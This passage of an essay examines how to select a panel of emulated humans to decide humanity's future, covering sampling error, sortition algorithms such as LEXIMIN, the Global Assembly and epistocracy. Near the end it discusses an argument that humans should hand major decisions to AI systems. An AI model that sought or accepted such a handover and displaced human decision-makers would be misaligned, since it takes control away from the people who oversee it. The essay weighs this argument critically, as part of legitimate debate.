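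An error of seven points is enough to reverse a close vote. If 52 per cent of humanity favoured a proposal, most of the panel would oppose it in about a quarter of draws. With 55 per cent in favour, that would happen in about 7 per cent.

A different formula gives the chance that the panel includes nobody from a group that makes up a share p of humanity:

chance of absence = (1 − p)ᵏ

A group making up 0.1 per cent of humanity has about 8 million people, roughly the population of Laos, but it would be absent from 82 per cent of random draws of about 200 people. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member of a group, organisers need to draw k = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) people, where p is the group's share of humanity. For small groups this is close to 3 ÷ p, or about 300 people for a 1 per cent group and about 3,000 for a 0.1 per cent group.

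| Panel size | Margin on an even split | Chance that a 1% group is absent | Chance that a 0.1% group is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.9 points | 13% | 82% |
| 300 | 5.7 points | 5% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 2.2 points | almost nil | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1.8 points | almost nil | 5% |
| 20,000 | 0.7 points | almost nil | almost nil |

If humanity consisted of 1,000 groups of equal size, a randomly chosen panel of 200 people would include members of about 181 groups on average. To have a 95 per cent chance of including all 1,000, the panel would need about 9,900 members.

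### Whether the panel would choose as humanity would

A panel could leave out many groups and still choose what humanity would have chosen. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) studies when this happens. It models people and options as points in a space, where the distance from a person to an option measures how bad that option is for that person. The best option for humanity has the smallest total distance to everyone, while the panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its own members. Metric distortion is the expected total distance from everyone to the panel's choice, divided by the total distance from everyone to the best option, in the worst-case arrangement of people and options. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the panel's choice may be twice as far from people, on average, as the best option.

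In one example, ten people face three options with total costs of 101, 39 and 49. Some pairs of people would choose the best option, but others would choose the worst, which costs 2.59 times as much. A pair drawn at random picks the worst option 38 per cent of the time, and the expected cost is about 1.66 times the minimum.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the ratio can't exceed 3 for any lottery that gives everyone the same chance of a seat. Suppose panel members are on average a distance x from humanity's best option. If they choose another option, it is no further from them on average, so the two options are at most 2x apart. The panel's choice is therefore at most 2x further from any person than the best option is. Because the lottery is fair, the expected value of x is humanity's average distance from the best option, so the expected average distance from the panel's choice is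 at most three times the minimum. A selection rule without a lottery can't guarantee a ratio much better than 5 with a small panel, since the options might happen to suit exactly the people it picks.

The bound of 3 also holds for a panel of one, so organisers cannot use it to justify scanning 200 people. Adding members also does not always improve the result of a fair lottery. If humanity splits into two equal camps and a coin toss makes one whole camp the panel, everyone has the same chance of a seat, but the distortion can still be close to 2.

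A larger panel does help if organisers draw each member independently of which camp the others belong to and the number of options is limited. With m options, Caragiannis and colleagues guarantee an expected cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum if the panel has at least this many members:

k = (25 ÷ 2ε²) × ln(144m ÷ ε)

For ten options and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the formula gives about 12,000 members. For 1,000 options it gives about 17,700, because each tenfold increase in options adds only about 2,900 members. The guarantee is much weaker for a panel of about 200, whose expected cost could be 62 per cent above the minimum with two options and 87 per cent above it with 1,000.

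Panels may do much better than this in practice. In experiments with survey data from Austria and the United States, the average distortion fell quickly towards 1 with panels of no more than 40. But the researchers calculated distances from traits such as sex and education, and used the survey respondents as the options. The experiments show that a small panel can find a typical person, which is easier than finding a policy that suits people with conflicting values.

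### The chance of a very bad panel

A random lottery can work well on average and still produce a disastrous result in rare cases. Suppose 200 people in the world want one thing and everyone else wants the opposite. The lottery could draw exactly those 200, and their choice would go against the wishes of about 41 million times as many people as the best option would. The chance of this is about one in 10¹⁶⁰⁸, which is too small to plan for, but less extreme bad luck is more likely.

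*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely a random panel is to choose an option far from humanity's best one. By its formula, if the average person's distance from the best option is one unit, a panel of 200 would choose an option more than three units from the best in fewer than one draw in 100,000, and more than two and a half units away in fewer than 2 per cent of draws. These limits hold for any number of options, even infinitely many. However, an option three units from the best could still be up to four times as far from the average person as the best option is. There is no such guarantee at two units, because if humanity is almost evenly split between two distant options, even a large panel may side with the slightly smaller half.

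Fair Greedy Capture limits how bad any possible panel can be. For a panel of 200, it finds the 41 million people who are closest together, picks one of them at random, sets the rest aside and repeats. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no panel chosen this way can exceed 127 times the minimum cost. In their experiments, the method also avoided most of the bad panels that a simple lottery sometimes produced. But organisers must know where everyone stands before the draw. They could use census traits, but they don't know what 8.2 billion people think about the long-term future.

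### Decisions with many dimensions

Comparing averages is a poor test of whether a panel resembles humanity. Suppose half of humanity answers a question with 0 and half with 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. A panel of 200 people who all answer 0.5 has the same average, but nobody on it holds either view.

Brustle and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which detects this. If the panel's answers are heaps of sand along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to reshape them into humanity's heaps, where work is the fraction of the sand moved multiplied by how far it moves. The panel of moderates has a distance of 0.5 because all its sand has to move half the length of the scale. A panel with 110 members at 0 and 90 at 1 has a distance of only 0.05.

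For questions of this kind, the number of panel members needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the population. Matching humanity on many separate questions requires only slightly more members, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions.

Choosing one policy that settles many questions at once is harder. Brustle and colleagues show that when a panel divides a budget among several projects, the number of members it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects. This fits the earlier result about options. If each of 20 projects can receive one of ten amounts, there are up to 10²⁰ possible budgets, and the logarithm of the number of possible budgets is proportional to the number of projects.

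They also prove that no other way of using the panel's answers could avoid this growth. In their proof, the projects come in pairs, each person cares about only one project, and the two projects in a pair have almost equal support. With 100 projects in 50 pairs, a panel of 200 would have about four members per pair. Four people are too few to show whether support is split 51 to 49 or 49 to 51, so the panel would often fund the less popular project.

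A plan for humanity's future might have to settle how much to leave to later generations, what people owe to animals, whether to create new kinds of minds and who may change the rules. Nobody knows how many independent dimensions such a plan has. To reach the same accuracy, organisers need about ten times as many members for 100 dimensions as for ten.

### When the panel writes its own options

The guarantee that grows with the number of options assumes that the options are fixed before the panel is drawn, which is rarely true of deliberation. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) points out that people create and refine their options as they deliberate. A panel could therefore write a plan that suits its own members unusually well.

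*Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) describes a case in which every small panel chooses badly. Everyone in a population is slightly more than one unit from a compromise. For every possible panel, there is a plan exactly one unit from its members and three units from everyone else. Each panel narrowly prefers its own plan, whose average distance from the population is almost three times that of the compromise. Convening many panels and combining their favourites would not help, because no panel's favourite is the compromise.

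The example needs a different plan for every possible panel, and there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁸ ways to choose 200 people from humanity. A short text still offers enough possibilities, because a vocabulary of a million words allows more 270-word sequences than there are possible panels. Most of these sequences are nonsense, so counting them greatly exaggerates the number of real options. But if organisers counted every 100-word sequence as an option, the formula from Caragiannis and colleagues would require about 17,000 members to keep the expected cost within twice the minimum.

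*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) offers a more useful way to measure an open-ended choice. The goal is to produce a short list of statements that represents a population's opinions by consulting only some of its members. A small sample would not be enough if any set of people could have a statement that appealed to them and nobody else, but real opinions probably have more structure than that. For example, if people differ along three dimensions and prefer statements close to their own position, no statement can appeal to people at two opposite extremes and repel everyone in between. The paper proves that when opinions are limited in complexity like this, a random sample is very likely to be enough, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. It does grow with the complexity of opinion, which nobody has measured for humanity's long-term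 values.

Organisers could partly restore the simpler guarantee by having one group write the options and another choose among them. The panel might publish ten plans, and a new random sample could pick one. The guarantee would cover only the choice among those ten, so it would not help if the panel had missed a better plan.

Very small groups could also do the choosing. In Goel and colleagues' model, randomly chosen groups of three each compare two options, and the winner is the option that beats the most others. This reduces the distortion to 2.78, whereas no deterministic voting rule based only on people's rankings can guarantee less than 3. Larger groups bring the distortion closer to 1. The group size needed to reach a given distortion doesn't depend on the number of options, although the number of groups does.

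### Doubts about the models

Caragiannis and colleagues assume that the panel finds the option that is best for its members overall. Brustle and colleagues object that members may run out of time or misstate their preferences to get their way, and that the option with the lowest total cost may be unfair to some of them. Emulations would have plenty of time to deliberate, but also to learn how to manipulate one another. The budget results allow for a panel that misses its best option. If the panel chooses a budget whose total cost to its members is 30 per cent above the lowest possible, the expected cost to humanity is at most 30 per cent above the minimum, plus a sampling error.

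Larger groups can make such failures more likely. Goel and colleagues cite research in which people began conforming to others in groups of about five, and conversation became less candid in groups of more than eight. To keep groups to eight or fewer, a panel of 200 would probably have to split into at least 25.

Preferences are also fixed in the models, but panel members would change one another's minds. Statisticians allow for this dependence by calculating an effective sample size, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the correlation between the views of people in the same group. If discussion produced a correlation of only 0.05, a panel of 200 would be about as informative as 18 people who had thought about the question separately. Organisers could divide the panel into ten groups that never met and check whether they reached similar conclusions.

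The model also treats the harm an option does to a person as a distance between them. This assumption is less obvious but matters more to small peoples, because it limits how differently two options can affect people. Suppose plan A would do one unit of harm to each of 99.9 per cent of humanity, and plan B would do them none. The two plans can then be at most one unit apart, so choosing B over A can't do anyone more than one extra unit of harm. The model therefore can't represent a plan that is slightly more convenient for most people but destroys the homeland of a few.

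Without that assumption, the remaining 0.1 per cent might lose 10,000 units each under plan B. The average loss across humanity would then be ten units under plan B, compared with one unit under plan A. A panel with one member from this small group would choose A if it added up its members' losses honestly. But 82 per cent of random panels of 200 would have no such member and would choose B.

### Representing the average or giving minorities a voice

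*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) suggests that people may care less about how close the whole panel is to them than about whether it includes a few members like themselves. It compares two panels for a 40-year-old, one with members aged 40, 40, 20 and 60 and the other with members aged 30, 30, 50 and 50. The average age difference is ten years for both, but only the first includes anyone aged 40.

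One test of proportional representation fails a panel if some group could use its proportional share of the seats to choose representatives whom everyone in the group would prefer. A simple lottery passes an approximate version of this test on average, but individual panels can fail badly. Ebadian and Micha designed Fair Greedy Capture so that every panel it produces passes an approximate version.

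Even perfect proportionality does little for small groups. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) uses a rule that entitles a group to a seat if it is at least as large as the population divided by the number of seats. For a panel of 200, that is 41 million people. A people of 8.2 million would need a panel of at least 1,000, and a people of one million would need at least 8,200. With a simple lottery, the panel in either case would have to be about three times as large to have a 95 per cent chance of including someone from that people. It would have to be about nine times as large to have the same chance of including at least five, enough to show some of the disagreement within the group.

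Organisers also can't guarantee that they include every combination of traits. Kalaycı and Micha note that just six traits with three possible values each produce more than 700 groups.

Organisers could reserve seats for small peoples, but on a panel of fixed size this would overrepresent them. Suppose 100 peoples each make up 0.1 per cent of humanity. If each had one seat on a 200-seat panel, a tenth of humanity would have half the votes. The panel could avoid this by letting those members speak and propose plans while giving their votes less weight, but the majority could still outvote them on a question that mattered far more to them than to anyone else.

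Small groups could also take turns holding a seat. In an example from Kalaycı and Micha, a panel has four seats for a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter, and two others an eighth each. The two smallest groups share the last seat by alternating between panels. Similarly, 15 successive panels of 200 could include 3,000 people. Taking turns would protect small groups only if later panels could reverse earlier panels' decisions.

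Organisers who wanted a single decision could instead run more emulations at a lower speed. The hardware that runs 200 members at 1,000 times biological speed could run 3,000 at about 67 times, though this would require scanning another 2,800 brains. Each member would then have about 67 subjective years to think in a calendar year instead of 1,000. The larger panel would almost certainly be better for small peoples, since more time to think would not add members from peoples the lottery had missed.

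## How a stratified lottery would choose them

Organisers of citizens' assemblies pick the panel from a pool of volunteers by stratified lottery, a random choice among only those panels that contain chosen groups in set proportions. A simple draw would treat every volunteer alike, so a pool with too many graduates and too few farmers would produce a panel with the same imbalance.

### Quotas against equal chances

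Once random invitations have produced a pool of volunteers, organisers select a panel that meets quotas for traits such as sex, age and education. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, for example. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) points out that political theorists also want everyone to have the same chance of a seat, and that quotas nearly always prevent this. Suppose a group that makes up half of humanity supplies only 100 of 1,000 volunteers for a panel of 200. To give the group half the seats, organisers must select all 100 of its volunteers, while each of the other 900 has an 11 per cent chance.

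Flanigan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pool of five people and a panel of three. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an old man and Ella is an old woman. The panel must have two young people, one old person and at least one member of each sex. Of the ten possible trios, five meet these quotas:

- Alice, Bob and Ciara
- Alice, Bob and Dan
- Bob, Ciara and Dan
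- Alice, Dan and Ella
- Ciara, Dan and Ella

With three seats for five people, an equal chance would be 60 per cent each. But every valid panel has exactly one old member, so Bob's and Ella's chances must add up to 100 per cent, and at least one of them must have a chance of 50 per cent or less. The three young people share two seats, so their chances average 67 per cent. The table compares three ways of running the lottery.

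| Volunteer | Older algorithm (LEGACY) | LEXIMIN | All valid panels equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 58% | 67% | 60% |
| Bob | 67% | 50% | 60% |
| Ciara | 58% | 67% | 60% |
| Dan | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Ella | 33% | 50% | 40% |

### LEXIMIN

LEXIMIN, the algorithm Flanigan and colleagues designed, makes the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. In the small pool, the lowest chance can't exceed 50 per cent, so Bob and Ella get 50 per cent each. The next step raises the young people to 67 per cent each. One lottery with these chances picks Alice, Bob and Ciara a third of the time, each of Ella's two panels a quarter of the time, and each of the other two panels a twelfth of the time.

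Real pools have far too many valid panels to list, so the software starts with a few and calculates the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for the missing panel that would improve fairness most, adds it and recalculates. It repeats this until no missing panel would help. The lottery is then as fair as possible under the quotas, and the organisers draw one panel from it.

Older algorithms filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to make the quotas harder to meet later. Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with one of these, LEGACY, using data from ten assemblies in Europe and North America. In the largest pool, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4 per cent. LEGACY gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, whereas LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent. In the median assembly, 46 per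 cent of the pool had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

The people LEGACY almost never picked had several traits that were over-represented in the pool. They could not have made up for this by volunteering more often. Their chance of selection was typically less than a hundredth of the average, so they would have had to volunteer more than 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when 2 to 5 per cent of invited people volunteer. On a world panel, an algorithm of this kind might shut out urban graduates who like technology, who would be plentiful in the pool, even though the panel is meant to represent them too.

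LEXIMIN also lets organisers hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers converted LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 numbered panels and chose one by drawing its three digits with lottery machines. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that she had a 4.7 per cent chance of being selected. If an emulated panel were chosen this way, people who suspected its organisers of picking their friends could check the list and the draw.

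However, LEXIMIN makes chances as equal as possible only among people who volunteered, so it does not correct for the effect of refusals. Its quotas also cover single traits, not combinations of them, so a panel could meet its quotas for women and for old people with hardly any old women. In the assembly with the largest pool, both algorithms missed the right share for some pairs of traits by more than 15 percentage points.

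### Drawing from every valid panel

Many different lotteries can give each person the chance that LEXIMIN has fixed. In the small pool, organisers could rule out the panel of Alice, Bob and Dan and adjust the probabilities of the other four panels so that all five people keep the same chances. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, object that the choice between such lotteries depends on details of the software. In practice the software settles on a small set of panels, so some volunteers might almost always serve together and others might never do so.

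They propose making every valid panel equally likely. Statisticians call this the maximum-entropy lottery, where entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. In theory, organisers could run it by drawing whole panels at random until one met the quotas, but for a real assembly this would take far too long.

Their program instead counts the valid panels and builds a panel one person at a time. In the small pool, Alice is on three of the five panels, so the program includes her with probability 3/5. Two of her three panels also include Bob, so if she is chosen, he joins her with probability 2/3. The last seat goes to Ciara or Dan with equal probability. The chance of drawing Alice, Bob and Ciara is therefore 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/5, the same as for every other panel. If there are too many quotas to handle at once, the program counts the panels that meet some of them and discards any draw that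 breaks the rest.

The program could draw a panel in 78 of 86 real cases. The eight cases where it failed all had quotas for at least eight traits, and most had large panels, so the program might well be unable at present to draw a world panel of 200 with a long list of traits.

The main benefit of the maximum-entropy lottery is variety. Across 39 assemblies, its panels contained about 11 per cent more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's. De Azevedo and Gölz also removed the quotas for one trait at a time, such as age, and found that the maximum-entropy lottery's panels still met the removed quotas more often than LEXIMIN's. In many cases, none of the panels in LEXIMIN's small set met them. Organisers of a panel on humanity's values would almost certainly overlook some trait that mattered, so this may be the best reason to prefer the newer method.

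This lottery makes people's chances less equal. Ella's chance falls to 40 per cent because she is on only two valid panels, while Dan's rises to 80. In 47 real assemblies, the lowest chance averaged 3.4 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent under LEXIMIN. Public draws also become less exact. With 1,000 volunteers and a published list of 10,000 panels, a person's chance on the list could differ from their true chance by up to 2.5 percentage points. A hybrid version aims for LEXIMIN's chances and makes the lottery as unpredictable as those chances allow. It kept nearly all the variety, but it is slow, and the researchers could run it on only 48 of the 86 cases.

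Volunteers might also lie, since organisers usually rely on what people report about themselves. De Azevedo and Gölz cite earlier work showing that in a large enough pool, people who misreport their traits can make their selection under LEXIMIN almost certain. Under the same assumptions, no method resists such lying better than the maximum-entropy lottery. A seat on a panel that might settle humanity's future would tempt people to lie much more than a seat on a local assembly about a bypass, which few would cheat to get.

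### Which traits make people feel represented

Both algorithms start from a list of quotas written by someone else. The UK survey in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (September 2026), by Kalayci and colleagues, tested which traits belong on the list. Respondents cared most about political party or, for a climate assembly, concern about the climate, but no profile showed both. A second survey, also about a climate assembly, showed 576 people profiles with both traits. Party mattered most, then climate concern, ahead of age, sex, ethnicity, disability, education, region and whether someone lived in a town or the country.

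Opinions vary with age and education, but in one test, demographic quotas balanced panels' levels of climate concern no better than simple random draws. The researchers drew 250 panels of 40 from the first survey's 1,151 respondents under each of several sets of quotas, then calculated what share of a panel's members would have to be replaced for it to match the whole pool's levels of climate concern. The average was 9.4 per cent, or nearly four members, with simple random draws and 9.5 per cent with quotas for seven demographic traits. Adding party lowered it only to 9.1 per cent, although party and climate concern were moderately correlated. Quotas for climate concern itself lowered it to 3.5 per cent, or between one and two members.

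The surveys covered only the UK, and respondents compared imaginary individuals, so the results don't show how people would judge a complete panel. The answers also suggest that no list of traits would satisfy everyone. When asked what else would matter, 27 people in the second survey mentioned qualities such as listening and openness, which was the most common theme. One respondent to the first survey wrote that "how and why they think and decide is relevant".

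If moral outlook behaves like climate concern, a panel that matched humanity in age, sex and schooling might reflect its range of values no better than a random draw. Organisers would have to ask volunteers about their values directly. That is fairly easy for a climate assembly because one question covers much of the disagreement, but no single question does that for a panel on humanity's long-term aims. Organisers could ask whether animals matter as much as people, whether scripture has the final word or whether an emulation is a person.

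Someone must therefore choose the questions, and that choice is a value judgement. A secular philosopher might ask what we owe to future generations but never think to ask what we owe to ancestors. The panel would then have its proper share of people who discount the future, but the share who feel bound by the wishes of the dead would be left to chance. Organisers would also need a worldwide survey to find out how common each answer was.

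They would then have to decide whether every view deserves its proportional share. If one person in twenty thought women should have no say in public life, a proportional quota would give that view ten seats. Many people would want to leave that quota out. They may be right, but they couldn't justify the omission on statistical grounds.

### Sampling the whole world

The Global Assembly, the first citizens' assembly to draw its members from the whole world, met online in 2021, when 100 people spent 68 hours discussing the climate and ecological crisis. Mellier and Wilson (2023), in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, describe how they and their fellow organisers selected the members. An algorithm used NASA population data to pick 100 points on the map, favouring places where more people live. At each point, a local organisation recruited several candidates.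 A second lottery then took one person from each point so that the whole group matched the world in age, sex, education and views on climate change.

The assembly's recorded make-up was close to its targets. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues' 2023 evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, reports that half the members were women. It also reports that 32 members did not think climate change was a global crisis, close to the target of 33 per cent. People who had stayed in education until at least age 20 were somewhat overrepresented, with 21 seats instead of 16. According to Democracy International's *Global Assembly*, 70 of the members earned ten dollars a day or less.

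Geography was harder to balance with so few seats. The 100 points fell in 49 countries and territories. Singapore had a member, but Japan and Mexico, each with over 120 million people, had none. The draw also missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change.

Recruitment on the ground caused further problems. Hosts were supposed to knock on doors or find people at least two steps removed from their own acquaintances. Curato and colleagues interviewed members and found that some were the hosts' friends, colleagues or acquaintances from language courses. Covid lockdowns made door-knocking impossible in many places. A host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street, and hosts under authoritarian governments found it hard to invite random people to a political event. Other hosts were short of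 time or lived far from their point on the map.

In those places, only the location was chosen at random. The final table of ages and education levels can't show this, because a host's friend can fill a quota as well as a stranger can. Curato and colleagues add that in a close-knit community a host may know everybody, so recruiting people two removes away might be impossible. Recruiting for a brain scan would probably make the problem worse, because people would have to trust the recruiter far more than they would for a series of video calls.

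The range of opinion in the discussions was also narrower than the quotas would lead one to expect. Although about a third of the members did not see climate change as a global crisis, the evaluators found no climate denial and no deep criticism of capitalism in the small-group discussions they studied. They suspect that the selection of expert evidence narrowed the debate, and they report that members often treated facilitators as teachers. The quota question may also help explain the absence of denial, since a person can doubt that climate change is a global crisis without denying that it is happening. Even when a quota brings in dissenters, the way organisers run the discussion affects whether they speak up.

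Language was another difficulty. Members took part in their first languages, with hosts interpreting live, but English served as the common language between groups and the quality of translation varied. Interpreters working at biological speed would be too slow for a panel running 1,000 times faster, so its members would have to learn one another's languages, which they would have time to do.

In September 2024, a coalition of about 40 organisations launched a successor with a planned membership of 300, Democracy Without Borders reported. The assembly that met online between January and March 2026 had 105 members from 60 countries and territories, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. The members spent 42 hours on food and climate change. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, the organisers had changed the draw to require at least 60 countries,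 cap the number of members from any country or UN region, and give people in the most climate-vulnerable countries slightly better odds. These rules reduce the risk of missing the places with most at stake, but they deliberately make people's chances of selection unequal.

Local partners still found the candidates. Global Citizens' Assembly recounts that Anna Mbabazi, a farmer from a Ugandan village, received a phone call inviting her to apply and then won the lottery at her location. The second stage is only as random as the list of people who get such calls, and hosts could again have invited people they already knew.

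### Who sets the quotas

The organisers of the 2021 assembly had no mandate, because no world government exists to give one. Ten people representing the founding organisations were in charge of its strategy. According to Participedia, several funders, including British and European foundations and the Scottish Government, gave nearly $1 million. Curato and colleagues recommended that future organisers consider making the governing group resemble the assembly's members. The makeup of the governing group would matter more for an emulated panel, because whoever wrote the quotas would decide which disagreements were certain to be represented on the panel and which were left to chance.

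Governments would probably want states to be the main strata. One seat for each of the UN's 193 members would leave only seven of the 200 seats, and would give Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people as many seats as India's 1.4 billion. If seats followed population, fewer than 40 countries would have enough people for a whole seat. State quotas would also hide peoples such as the Kurds, who live across several countries and are a majority in none. Drawing points on a map avoids most of this, because it selects people by where they live, whichever state governs them. Organisers could add loose regional limits to prevent a very unrepresentative draw. In 2021 the cap on large countries barely affected the two largest, since China and India each had 18 members and about 18 per cent of the world's population.

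A panel on values has more reason to stratify by religion than by nationality, but religious labels are crude. Organisers could fill a quota for Muslims entirely with Sunnis, or one for Christians with people who never go to church. In countries that punish people for leaving their religion, an atheist would have good reason to lie on the form. Asking people whether faith settles moral disputes would give organisers more relevant information, though this question would also need anonymity to get honest answers.

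The world has about 7,000 languages, too many for proportional quotas, but organisers could require members from a minimum number of language families. This would mainly let more non-members hear a member explain the panel's work in their own language.

A reasonable design would therefore set quotas for where people live and how they answer a few direct questions about values, then draw at random from all the panels that meet those quotas. A separate group of several hundred people, drawn by location alone and not scanned, could choose the questions after consulting a worldwide version of the UK survey. The group would have to look beyond the survey's averages. British respondents gave little weight to whether a member shared their disability status, but most of them were probably not disabled, and the trait may matter a great deal to people who are.

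Some people would refuse to join this first group, as with any other, but far more would agree to a few weeks of meetings than to a brain scan. The group should finish its work before anyone sees the pool of volunteers, because people who knew who had volunteered could work out which quotas would seat the candidates they favoured.

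## Choosing by lottery or choosing the wisest

A stratified lottery treats all volunteers as equally fit to decide. Someone who thinks humanity's future is too important for that might choose panel members for their judgement instead. These members would be trustees, and it would matter little whether they resembled the rest of humanity.

Political theorists call the general idea epistocracy. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* defines it as the view that competent people should hold political power, primarily or exclusively. For the panel, the argument has three premises: some people judge moral questions better than others, organisers can identify them, and their better judgement justifies letting them decide.

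### Whether some people judge better

The first premise is hard to reject. According to *Authority and Expertise*, if nobody had political expertise, it would be hard to make sense of how we criticise politicians and choose between candidates. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts this premise, although he opposes epistocracy. He needs only a minimal idea of moral truth, in which the claim "sex discrimination is unjust" is true if sex discrimination is unjust. Some people are more mistaken about such claims than others.

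Small differences in judgement could matter a great deal. Suppose 201 panel members vote independently on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. If each member is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 61 per cent of the time. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 99.8 per cent of the time. This calculation comes from the jury theorem of Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician.

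Under the theorem, a majority of 20,001 members who were each right 51 per cent of the time would be right about as often as a majority of the 201 better judges. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that drawing a small group by lot has the reverse effect, because fewer voters of the same ability are less likely to reach the right answer. Organisers who can scan only 200 people therefore have a reason to look for better judges. But the theorem assumes that members make up their minds separately, which they would be unlikely to do over 1,000 years of argument. And if members were right only 49 per cent of the time, the majority would usually be wrong, and adding members would make it wrong more often.

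A related theorem supports unequal votes. A group of independent voters is most likely to be right if each vote has a weight of ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right. A voter who is right 90 per cent of the time should have about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60 per cent of the time.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed giving highly educated people extra votes. According to Estlund, Mill had two motives. He did not want the largest class to be able to control politics without giving anyone else reasons, and he thought institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others.

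Mill's version of epistocracy avoids Aristotle's objection that a larger group might govern better than the few wisest people in it. Similarly, the top several candidates on a standardised test would do better working together than the best candidate would alone, even though adding the others lowers the average. Mill could keep the larger group and still give its best-educated members more influence.

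### How organisers would recognise them

Mill wrote that in giving the wiser of two people more weight, "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is". Education is a convenient substitute for wisdom because organisers can check it. But an emulation could finish a four-year degree in about a day and a half of calendar time, so organisers could choose people at random and then educate them. A test of competence would be useful mainly for qualities that teaching can't supply.

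In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls described such qualities in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. His "competent moral judges" are people of at least normal intelligence who know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, along with the facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, reconsider their opinions when they hear new evidence, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also understand the interests in conflict, from experience or by imagining what those interests mean to the people who have them.

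Rawls avoided defining competence by the conclusions a judge reaches, because he wanted to use competent people's judgements to test moral principles. The test would be circular if he had chosen people who already accepted those principles. He also warned against ideologies that give a particular race, class or institution a monopoly on moral knowledge. Organisers who followed Rawls could not require members to be utilitarians, for example, or to have a doctorate in philosophy.

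However, Rawls trusted these judges mainly on familiar questions. He wanted their judgements on actual conflicts of interest, preferably ones that are not especially difficult and are likely to arise in ordinary life. The judge must not stand to gain from the decision, and other competent judges must tend to agree. Panel members would be deciding unfamiliar questions about a future they expected to live in. A person could meet all Rawls's criteria for judging neighbours' disputes and still have no special insight into whether humanity should fill the galaxy with emulations.

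Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom, often by asking people to reason about a dispute and rating whether they admit the limits of their knowledge, consider other viewpoints and look for compromise. These habits would probably improve the panel's discussions. But a high score for discussing a family quarrel doesn't show that someone will reason well about values for centuries. Researchers can't follow anyone for that long. They also can't check a moral judgement as they would a weather forecast, by comparing it with what happened. They would need some other moral judgement that they trusted more.

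*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) suggests ways to test AI systems before they take over major decisions, and organisers could adapt some of these to people. One test is to ask professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. Another is to see whether it makes good decisions when less is at stake, such as when running a company. With human candidates, the first test would let one profession choose the panel. The second would show whether candidates were prudent when they could learn from results, which they couldn't do with a single permanent decision.

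Expert philosophers also disagree about questions that could matter enormously. Bentham's Bulldog compares totalism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, with critical-level theories, on which adding a happy life is good only if its welfare is above some level. A world that is ideal on one theory might have about 1 per cent of its potential value on the other, or even be bad. A test of philosophical skill would not show which theory is right, and a panel of highly skilled people could be seriously wrong if the test happened to favour supporters of the wrong theory.

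### From knowing better to deciding

Even a perfect test would not establish the third premise. Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Bentham's Bulldog compares voters to people who know nothing about cancer treatment and doubts that anyone needs their input before developing new treatments. But in Estlund's medical example, a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. The doctor's knowledge gives the patient a good reason to consent.

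Bentham's Bulldog also argues that, on several plausible views, the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. This argument can be used to support a panel of wise emulations, but if an AI system judged better, it would also favour giving the decision to the AI. Anyone who still wants a human panel needs a reason besides the quality of its decisions.

Estlund's own objection depends on what he calls the qualified acceptability requirement, under which nobody may rule others on grounds that some of them could reject from a "qualified" point of view. A view can qualify even if it is mistaken, but not if it is crazy or vicious. Even if the pope really did know God's will, atheists could reasonably reject Catholic doctrine as a justification for coercing them. In the same way, a devout farmer could reasonably deny that a secular philosopher is the better judge of how humanity should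 live.

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy with the weaker claim that incompetent people should not have power over others. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on the blog Bet On It, reports that he denies committing the expert/boss fallacy. He can avoid it because he doesn't claim that competent people are entitled to power. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he considers the possibility that democracy is unjust because it lets incompetent people decide, and that epistocracy is also unjust because it fails Estlund's requirement. He argues that even then, restricting the vote would be the lesser injustice. This gives organisers a reason to exclude very poor judges, but it doesn't justify searching for the 200 wisest people alive.

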